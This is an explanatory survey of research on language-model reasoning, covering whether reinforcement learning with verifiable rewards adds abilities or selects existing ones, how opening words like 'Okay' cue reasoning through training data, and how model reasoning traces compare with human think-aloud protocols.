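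Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues inserted it wherever the model began a new heading straight after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they inserted it wherever it was among the model's five most probable next tokens, accuracy was 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Pausing helps when there is something to check, but a fixed rule often interrupts reasoning that was going well.

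A simple classifier could find the positions where training had changed the predictions most, using only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text. Given one such position and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. But restricting power sampling to those positions still gave only 9.8%. The base model's uncertainty can therefore be used to find where the choice of token matters, but not which token to choose.

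Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect errors in its reasoning. This ability would resemble the assessor that Harth thought language models lacked. But Zhang's experiments do not establish that training has this effect, because they tested only fixed rules for inserting words and did not separate the effect of useful checks from that of changed wording.

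### What the base model can already reach

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once, the trained model 61.4%, and the combined system 67.5%. The same pattern held for the 8B models, at 68.3%, 66.8% and 72.5%. The combined system's lead over the trained 4B model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance.

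Both systems get the same number of attempts, but the combined system uses more computing power because it runs two models for every token. Drawing whole responses from both models, with 92% from the trained one, reached only 61.5%, so combining the models within a response helped more than pooling their attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves that training created new lines of reasoning. Researchers still dispute what training adds when a model has hundreds of attempts.

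A perfect checker choosing among 256 base-model attempts would therefore be right about three times as often as a single attempt by the trained model. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck may therefore explain some of the base model's successes, but it cannot explain all of them. On these problems, the base model often produces a correct answer, and power sampling fails because a response's probability is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

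### Where the opening words come from

The effect of "Alright" seems strange, since the word has nothing to do with mathematics. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) traces such effects to the text that base models learn from. It mainly studies Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public.

A base model's low single-attempt score partly reflects how often it does not try to reason at all. In one problem, the 834 students who take music are two-thirds of a school, and Olmo has to find the total number of students. It can begin its response with "Answer" and immediately give 1,002, which is wrong. If it begins with a blank line and "Okay", it works through the problem and finds the correct total of 1,251. Forcing Olmo to begin every response with a blank line and "Okay" raises its MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version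 trained with reinforcement learning.

Selecting among several responses can make up for a missing cue. Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a vote over nine responses to match its accuracy from a single response with the cue, and Qwen3-14B needed a vote over 18.

Wang and colleagues also had one model start a response and another finish it. On MATH500, the score was 78% when the trained Olmo wrote the opening and the base model wrote the rest, but 44%, hardly better than the base model alone, when the roles were swapped. On this benchmark, the opening therefore accounts for practically all of the gain from training. Results on AIME 2024 were less consistent. The cue raised Olmo from 12% to 23%, well short of the trained model's 35%, but it raised Qwen3-14B from 10% to 30%, slightly above its trained version, which had been trained only on the easier MATH problems.

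The explanation for "Okay" lies in a late stage of Olmo's training, before any reinforcement learning. The training text at that stage includes synthetic reasoning traces, which other models wrote, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues edited the text and repeated part of that stage. In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The MATH500 scores were:

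| Forced opening | Original text | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also moved to short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

Before the edit, a response that began with "Chicken" was likely to turn into a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, "Chicken" led to careful reasoning about the actual problem, though the model still used the word for birds and food elsewhere. "Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, probably because the model had learned that association even earlier. It lost the effect once the word introduced short questions. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step".

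The effect does not require much reasoning text. Reasoning traces make up 0.55% of the tokens in the published training mix of a second model, SmolLM3-3B, yet renaming their opening raised the score with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%.

### A base model that has already learned from reasoning

The base models in these experiments, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, had already learned from many worked traces by other models. The term "base model" is therefore misleading here, because it suggests a model that has learned only from text people wrote for other purposes, so that any reasoning must come from how someone samples and selects. If the models that wrote the traces had trained on their own successful attempts, as leading reasoning models do, then selection had shaped the base models before anyone sampled from them.

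When Olmo writes "Okay, let's see" and later goes back to check its work, it may be copying habits that another model learned partly from people and partly through training on answers. Olmo's wording is therefore poor evidence that sampling alone leads to human-like reasoning.

It is unclear how far this applies to other models. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether "Alright" has the same origin. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 2% on MATH500 without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that its training text may have contained a different kind of reasoning data. A fairer test of what sampling can do alone would use a base model whose full training text is public and contains no model-written reasoning.

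## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model makes, whatever the base model has learned from its training text. In RLVR, a model attempts each training problem several times, usually 8 or 16, and a program checks the final answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for a hundred rounds or more. STaR filters attempts in the same way but discards the wrong ones, whereas RLVR also learns from them.

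### How training selects

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. A correct attempt earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The adjustment applies to the whole attempt, so an invalid step in a successful attempt also becomes more likely.

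If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight includes a success 0.8% of the time. Even after 20 groups, there is only a 15% chance that the problem has contributed anything.

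The model can still improve on a problem where every sampled attempt fails, because training on other problems changes the same network. Some algorithms also give each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it to the others in its group, so they can make wrong attempts less likely even when none are correct.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. The study started the current debate and was a runner-up for best paper at the NeurIPS conference. In mathematics, they compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. Both versions of a model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and were allowed hundreds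 of attempts at each problem, or in some cases a thousand.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by guessing.

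Lucky guesses do not explain the mathematics results either. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for school word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained models' chains also fell within the range of what the base models tend to produce.

Yue's group concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". On this view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the base model to favor the answers that a selector would otherwise have to pick out at test time. Zhang and colleagues' AIME results fit this, since their base and trained models solved nearly the same share of problems at least once in 256 attempts. Yue's group contrasts RLVR with distillation, which can extend the range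 of problems a model solves by training it on a stronger model's solutions.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Coverage could also fall because training goes on too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)<sup>256</sup>, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which makes rare solutions to other problems rarer.

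The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, which was most of its decline during training.

Chen and colleagues tested whether training also added abilities by tracking 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The problems came from three tests outside the training set. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. Many of these gains could be due to chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256. In 43 of the 70 cases, the trained model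 had exactly one correct attempt. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a single problem at five or more correct attempts, and only three problems reached that level.

The losses are better established than the gains. By epoch 20, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems but failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. The base model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times.

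When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Each of these attempts earned −1, so training made wrong answers less likely without ever rewarding a right one. That left more probability for other answers, including correct ones that the base model already gave very rarely. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage, but it is weak evidence that training created new reasoning.

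Chen's group then built a training method that drops a problem once the model solves it in at least four of eight attempts. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, while pass@1 rose by 9 to 13 points. Training can apparently make a model much more reliable without reducing the range of problems it can solve, but the evidence that training expands that range comes mostly from those three problems.

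### Solutions that training makes rare

A fall in coverage is also a poor measure of lost ability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 make 24. A computer can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could see which ones a model stopped producing.

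They trained Qwen2.5-3B and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose steeply and then fell, which fits the overtraining argument. Unlike Yue's models, the trained model still had higher coverage than its base model after 256 attempts. But that comparison overstates the benefit of training, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs followed the required format.

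Zhou and Li then began the fully trained model's responses with openings it rarely chose, such as "4 ×". This raised its success rate with solutions that begin that way from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50 of training, the rate with the openings supplied was only 11.3%. Training had therefore made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them. The falling coverage alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost this ability.

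### Help from a teacher, and questions that need a search

Cai's group tried to get some correct attempts to reward on problems where all of a model's attempts fail. They drew 256 attempts per problem to find the ones a model never or almost never solved. They then took 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with ordinary GRPO. Three such rounds raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

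Cai and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning that moves past the base model's limit, but their method includes distillation, which Yue's group had already exempted from its claim. Sixty solutions is far less data than distillation usually uses. The models may have learned new methods from them, or the solutions may have cued reasoning the models could already do, as "Okay" did for Olmo.

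Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used no teacher for their reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of documents, with 200 training questions. They then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems:

| Type of problem | Original model | After RL | Gained | Lost |
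|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 5 | 1 |

A sequential question might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the model has to find the director's name before searching for the nationality. On these questions, the trained model was slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%, but pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of what Yue's group found.

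Five gains and one loss are too few to establish the difference. If training had no effect, six changes would split at least five to one in the trained model's favour about 11% of the time. The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. A version trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the sequential ones. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine sequential questions that this version missed, and the reverse happened once. Practice at searching did not carry over to mathematics, but this result provides little evidence about training on mathematics, because the training questions contained none.

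Zhai and colleagues call the gain an expansion of what the model can do, but their explanation is close to Yue's. Most of the trained model's search queries were ones the original model was also likely to write, and both models stopped benefiting after two rounds of searching. Training had a larger effect on how the model reasoned about the documents it found. They conclude that training shifted probability among strategies the original model already had.

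### Small gains at every step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how shifting probability in this way could make a previously hopeless problem solvable. (This is a different group from the one that studied opening words.) Because the chances of independent steps multiply, a moderate improvement at each step becomes an enormous one over a long chain:

| Steps | All right, at 0.5 per step | At least one success in 256 attempts, at 0.5 per step | All right, at 0.9 per step |
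|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 12% |

A model that gets each step right half the time would almost certainly fail a 20-step problem 256 times in a row. If it got each step right 90% of the time, it would usually solve the problem within about eight attempts. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% multiplies the chance of solving a 10-step problem by 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 360, and a 20-step problem by about 127,000. A selector choosing among the original model's finished attempts at test time would need at least that many attempts to match the improvement.

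Training can improve the steps on short problems, where the model succeeds often enough to be rewarded, and the model can then use those steps in long problems. This avoids groups in which every attempt fails.

To test the idea, Wang's group trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations in four artificial systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, a simplified cipher machine, the model adds letter positions, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Before training, the models failed some of the chained problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems in at least 16 of 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. A 60% success rate on a chain of five operations would require about 90% accuracy per step.

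The jump from no successes to 60% cannot be due to chance, so it is much better evidence of newly solvable problems than the single successes in the overtraining study. Success on whole chains also correlated with the product of the success rates for the steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But average rewards started near zero even on single operations, so the models may have been learning the notation or the answer format as well as the operations. The skills also did not transfer beyond the four systems used in training, and the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

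### Does a rare success mean the model was already able?

Wang and colleagues say a model has gained a new ability if it reliably solves a problem that it previously could not solve in 128 attempts. Yue's group would presumably reply that the model could already do each step. Both descriptions fit the experiment, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability.

Yue's inference requires a cut-off for the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve nearly everything. Zhai's group defines a model's limit as what it could solve with unlimited attempts, but no experiment can measure that, and it would leave training almost nothing to add. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and defend 128 or 1,024 attempts as affordable. That is a sensible practical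 limit, but it would rise as computing got cheaper, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

No successes in a few hundred attempts is not proof of inability either. By a standard statistical rule, it shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/N, which is 4.7% for 64 attempts, 2.3% for 128 and 1.2% for 256. Studies of problems beyond a model's reach also differ in what they count as a gain:

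| Study | Out of reach before training | Gained after training | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, epoch 20 | 0 correct in 256 | At least 1 in 256 | 38 of 265 |
| Zhai and colleagues, sequential searches | 0 correct in 64 | At least 1 in 64 | 5 of 23 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 correct in 128 | At least 16 in 128 | 22.6% |

Pass@k also credits the model with picking out the correct answer, though a perfect selector does that. A base model that solves a contest problem once in 1,000 attempts has produced a valid solution along with 999 wrong answers, and nothing marks the right one. A person who needed an answer key to find their one correct solution would not usually claim they could solve the problem. Raising the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in three matters even if every successful chain was possible before. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency,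 so under his definition coverage after 1,000 attempts would not settle the question.

Yet the one success in 1,000 shows that the generator is far from random, because selection at that rate supplies at most about 10 bits of the information in a long valid solution. Yue's results therefore support only part of the selection account, since they suggest that RLVR mostly selects existing abilities but also that the generator already has considerable ability in mathematics.

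The trained models answer new problems in few attempts, which gives some support to the general-ability account. Chen's training drew about 160 attempts at each training problem, yet pass@1 improved on test problems that the model had never attempted, so selection during training had produced something reusable. Its reuse was limited, however. Skill at single operations carried over to longer chains in the same system, but skill at searching did not carry over to mathematics.

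These studies used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short and covered one kind of task. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RLVR methods of the time and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might lead to new reasoning. The companies with the strongest models do not release their base models, so outside researchers cannot check whether these could already solve, in a thousand attempts, the problems that the finished models solve.

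## People thinking aloud compared with model reasoning traces

Researchers could also test how human a reasoning trace is by recording people solving the same problems and comparing what they say with what models write. Psychologists usually record people using a think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. A trained reader or a program then labels each stretch of talk, for example as a plan, a calculation or a check.

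### What speech leaves out

The think-aloud study *Tell Us What You Really Think* includes a puzzle about what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Participants should voice whatever comes to mind on the way to an answer, without explaining or justifying it, because explaining can change how people think. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) discusses a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud alone had no effect on performance, but that performance improved when researchers also asked for something extra, such as explanations. In one of the exceptions, older adults who thought aloud during a test of abstract patterns gained an average of 11 IQ points, and nobody has established why.

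Thinking aloud also gives an incomplete record of a person's reasoning. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, points out that people can report only what they attend to, so they leave out steps they take automatically. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, a long pause can mean either that the task is very demanding or that the person is doing it automatically.

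Still, what people say carries information about how they think. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) found that adding people's speech to records of their behaviour led to different computational models of their thinking, and that these models made better predictions.

A language model's closest counterpart to thinking aloud is its raw trace, because the solution the user sees is much tidier. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), evaluative steps made up 18.8% of raw traces but only 5.4% of final solutions. But the experiments with rows of dots showed that even a raw trace may not reflect the calculation that produced the answer.

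### Coding 28 elements of reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison so far. The paper's first version had 54 human traces, and the current one has 1,346, from 236 people. The researchers wrote 30 problems that require no expertise: ten arithmetic stories, ten problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. In one diagnosis problem, a close friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts.

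Fifteen open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, each attempted every problem once, which gave 450 traces to compare with the human ones. A separate collection of 192,212 model traces covers other problems and includes no human traces. Kargupta and colleagues count 18 models in it, but one is a published dataset of edited traces about images.

The coding scheme has 28 elements. Four are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five are ways of managing one's own thinking, including self-awareness (judging what one knows or can do) and evaluation (judging whether the overall approach is working). Seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time, and twelve are operations, such as verifying a step or backtracking.

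GPT-4.1 marked the passages where each element appeared and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Longer traces contain more elements, and the models' traces had a median of 475 words, compared with 326 for people. Kargupta and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the overall median. For example, a score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace becomes 1.71.

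It is hard to tell how reliable this coding was. Two people scored a set of pilot traces by hand, then reviewed GPT-4.1's labels over several rounds while the team improved the instructions, but the account of this process does not report how often GPT-4.1 agreed with them. The only agreement figure, a moderate 0.593, comes from a separate exercise in coding research papers.

GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were correct. If it gave rambling transcripts lower scores for both coherence and correctness, the link between the two would look stronger in people than it is.

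### What failure looks like

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there after the adjustment for length. People scored higher on self-awareness and on context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances and of other people). The models' higher scores are probably partly due to speakers leaving out practised steps.

The two groups differed more in how their failed attempts read. The table gives average scores out of 2:

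| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

People's reasoning usually lost its coherence when they failed, but the models' reasoning hardly did. The type of problem doesn't fully explain this difference. On the open-ended cases alone, 99% of model traces were clearly coherent, whether or not the answer was right. For people, 54% of traces were clearly coherent, and those were much more likely to be correct than the rest.

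Kargupta and colleagues suggest that a person's words follow their thinking, so when the thinking becomes incoherent, the words do too, whereas a model may write locally consistent text by default. A reader would then find it hard to notice that a model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Self-awareness rose less in failed human traces than the paper's summary suggests. Some participants did say they were not good at this kind of problem, and self-awareness's share of the coded reasoning was 4.5 percentage points higher than in successful traces. But its average score barely changed, so its share grew mainly because other elements shrank.

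The models' failed traces did contain far less checking than their successful ones. The type of problem may partly explain this, since models also check less on open-ended problems. The finding also rests on few cases. People got 38% of the answers right, but the published averages imply that the models got about 80% right, which leaves only about 90 failed traces.

The paper concludes that the coded elements predict correctness better in people than in models. This holds for the share of reasoning given to each element, where the published differences imply that correct and incorrect human traces allocate about 16% of their reasoning differently, compared with 9% for models. But the average gap in scores is almost the same, at 0.23 for people and 0.24 for models, because checking separates right answers from wrong ones better in models.

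### Monitoring when nothing can be checked

People and models differ most clearly in how they monitor their own reasoning as problems become more open-ended. Between the arithmetic stories and the open-ended cases, the models' average scores fell by 0.76 for verification and 0.72 for evaluation, while people's fell by 0.16 and 0.08. Scores for self-awareness and goal management (setting and adjusting goals) rose slightly in people and fell in models.

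People therefore seem to monitor their own reasoning when there is no fixed procedure to follow, while models mostly check what they can recompute. Kargupta and colleagues think the models may have learned this checking from training on verifiable answers. That would fit the selection account, in which habits that lead to correct answers spread only where a program can check the answers. The difference is weaker evidence about ability, because the models still did better than people on these 30 problems overall, at least as judged by GPT-4.1.

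### Solving before understanding the problem

Kargupta and colleagues turned each trace into a graph to study the order of its elements. Each node is a coded passage, and each link shows that one passage follows another, lies inside it or covers nearly the same text. They then summarised many graphs as a chain of seven elements. A typical chain starts with the element that most often comes first and repeatedly follows the most common link to a new element. A successful chain instead follows the links most closely associated with correct answers.

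In the large collection, models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, doing so in 36% of traces on problems with a set procedure and 45% of traces on diagnosis problems. Successful chains for both types began with picking out the relevant details. So models often started building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was.

This compares typical model traces with successful ones, so it does not show that people behave differently. Kargupta and colleagues cite research in which expert problem-solvers first represent a problem by its underlying principles, while novices work from its surface features. In the 30 shared problems, the successful chains of people and models had five of their seven elements in common.

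The researchers also tested whether models do better when told to follow a successful chain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the chains into written instructions, which raised the accuracy of the strongest third of models from 59.0% to 64.3% but lowered that of the weakest third by 3.6 points. The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers that the judge used for dilemmas, so part of this gain may have come from answers resembling the reference rather than from better reasoning. The experiment also did not compare these instructions with other detailed instructions. Still, the results suggest, as the effect of "Okay" on Olmo did, that models can reason in ways that they usually do not.

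### Schoenfeld's episodes in model traces

A second coding scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld's research on how people do mathematics. He analysed hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and concluded that success depends on how solvers manage their knowledge as well as on how much they know. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. Exploring is a tentative search for an approach, and monitoring is commenting on progress, for example by saying that the work is getting messy.

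In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) added an episode for giving the answer and applied the scheme to 15 models' responses to 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences. On the 7,067 sentences that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.83, which corrects for chance agreement). This coding is much better tested than the coding of the 28 elements.

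The reasoning models followed a regular order. They analysed and planned early, did most of the calculation in the middle, and verified more and more towards the end. Ordinary models spent most of their text on calculation:

| Model | Analysing | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| Phi-4 (ordinary model) | 16% | 64% | 0.2% | 4% |

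The second row shows a very small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. It divides its text among the episodes much as R1 does, but on the text problems in Kargupta's large collection it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 84% for R1. A model can evidently copy how a good solver divides its work without being able to match its results, so this similarity alone is poor evidence of general ability.

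The order of episodes in a trace is related to whether its answer is correct. In 500 traces from five open models, correct answers were more likely when exploring led to monitoring or fresh analysis. Wrong answers were more likely when a trace contained a lot of exploring, or went straight from exploring to verifying or answering. So failed mathematical traces can contain signs of trouble even if they stay coherent. Li and colleagues did not code any human solvers, so their results cannot show whether people move between episodes in the same proportions.

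### What a filter on answers would explain

Both comparisons used one trace per model and problem, so any selection among attempts had taken place earlier, in training. On the selection account, a model trained on its successful attempts will rarely have been rewarded for an attempt in which the reasoning broke down, so its text should still read like a success when it fails. Kargupta and colleagues found roughly this. Filtering for correct answers would not by itself produce the signs of failure seen in people, because it removes most of the attempts that contain them.

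However, training on polished text would have the same effect. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice chemistry student and continue from what real students had said. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a solution to the whole problem. Its continuations were longer than the students' and stuck much more closely to what had come before. It also predicted that the students would get 69% of steps right, or 83% when it had more context, but they got only 36% right.

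Borchers and colleagues blame training text in which experts present finished solutions without hesitation or confusion. They add that models lack the working memory limits that cause many of the pauses and broken sentences in human speech. They used only ten students, and their short prompt did not describe how novices reason. Still, GPT-4.1 wrote this way in single, unfiltered continuations, so the style can occur without selecting among attempts when the model answers.

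The general-ability account makes a less definite prediction. A system with a broad ability to detect its own errors should use it on open-ended problems too, so the fall in written checking on those problems counts somewhat against the account. But such a system might monitor its reasoning without writing the checks down. Models can also seem more like people when their behaviour is compared instead of their text. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that reasoning at length moved models' inference strategies closer to people's.

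In a rough check using the published averages, keeping only the models' correct traces moves their average score further from the human average on 23 of the 28 elements. This is mostly because the models already scored higher than people, and their correct traces score higher still. Filtering by answer therefore makes traces slightly less human-like on these problems. But this filter keeps four traces in five, so it can make any feature at most 1.25 times as common. The result is weak evidence about hard problems, where a filter might keep one trace in a thousand. The correct traces also come disproportionately from the better models and the easier problems.

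### Comparing selected and unselected traces

For a direct test, researchers would draw hundreds of traces from one model on each problem. Coders who did not know the source of each trace would label a random sample of them, the ones a selector picked, and human traces on the same problem. Any resemblance to the human traces would come from the generator if the random sample showed it too, and from selection if only the selected traces did. Researchers could repeat the test after training the model on transcripts of people thinking aloud that keep their false starts, to separate selection from the effect of polished text.

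Nobody appears to have published a comparison of selected and unselected traces for any task. The Game of 24, a version of the Countdown puzzle that Zhou and Li used, would be a good task for this comparison. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) collected nearly 5,000 traces of people playing it and coded them as graphs of the moves the players considered. Language models did the coding almost as consistently as people.

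## Human judgement as sampling, and what response times show

Comparisons between traces and human speech usually assume that people do not reason by sampling and selection. Some psychologists think that people sample and select too. If they are right, evidence that a model works this way does not show that it lacks intelligence.

### Trial and error in thought

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that any real gain in knowledge, from biological evolution to scientific discovery, requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep the ones selected. In thinking, the variations are ideas, and the thinker tests them against a mental model of the world instead of the world itself. Campbell quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described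 ideas rising in crowds on a sleepless night and colliding until some of them locked together.

By "blind" Campbell meant that the thinker does not know in advance which idea will work and does not use the error in one attempt to correct the next. Some ideas can still be more likely than others. This account seems wrong for people, since someone who has tried all zeros on the seven cards learns from the failure. Campbell's answer was that such shortcuts rely on knowledge from earlier rounds of variation and selection. A chess player who considers only sensible moves searches less now because they learned which moves are sensible through earlier search. A model that has learned from its own filtered attempts is in a similar position.

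In *Cognitive Mechanisms in Human Creativity* (1998), the psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that creative people's variations are "sighted", because knowledge and aims guide them from the start. Campbell could reply that this knowledge came from earlier blind trials, but that reply makes his theory very hard to refute. It also leaves open how many attempts a person makes at a given problem, which later research on sampling has roughly estimated.

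### Two guesses from one person

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, immediately from some people and three weeks later from others. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the first guesses or the second guesses. Vul and Pashler estimated that asking yourself again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking another person, and that asking yourself again after three weeks helps about a third as much.

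If people stored a single best estimate and reported it each time, averaging a person's guesses would not reduce the error. It does, which suggests that each guess is a draw from a range of values the person considers plausible. Suppose someone's guesses are 10 points too high on average and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. One guess then has an average squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. The average of two independent guesses has 100 + 50 = 150, and averaging more guesses can't bring it below 100, because the bias remains. A majority vote among a language model's attempts likewise can't remove an error that most of the attempts share.

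But the experiment does not prove that people sample. Averaging would reduce any random error, including error that arises only when a person turns a fixed belief into a number. A second guess can also involve more than drawing another sample. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009) that averaging helped more when people first assumed their original answer was wrong and looked for reasons why. Similarly, revising failed programs for the ARC puzzles helped GPT-4o more than simply trying again did.

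### Why one sample may be enough

People often choose as if they had drawn only one or a few samples from what they believe. For example, if one of two lights comes on 70% of the time, many people predict it on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often by predicting it every time. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Noah Goodman and colleagues argue that deciding from so few samples can be sensible when sampling takes time.

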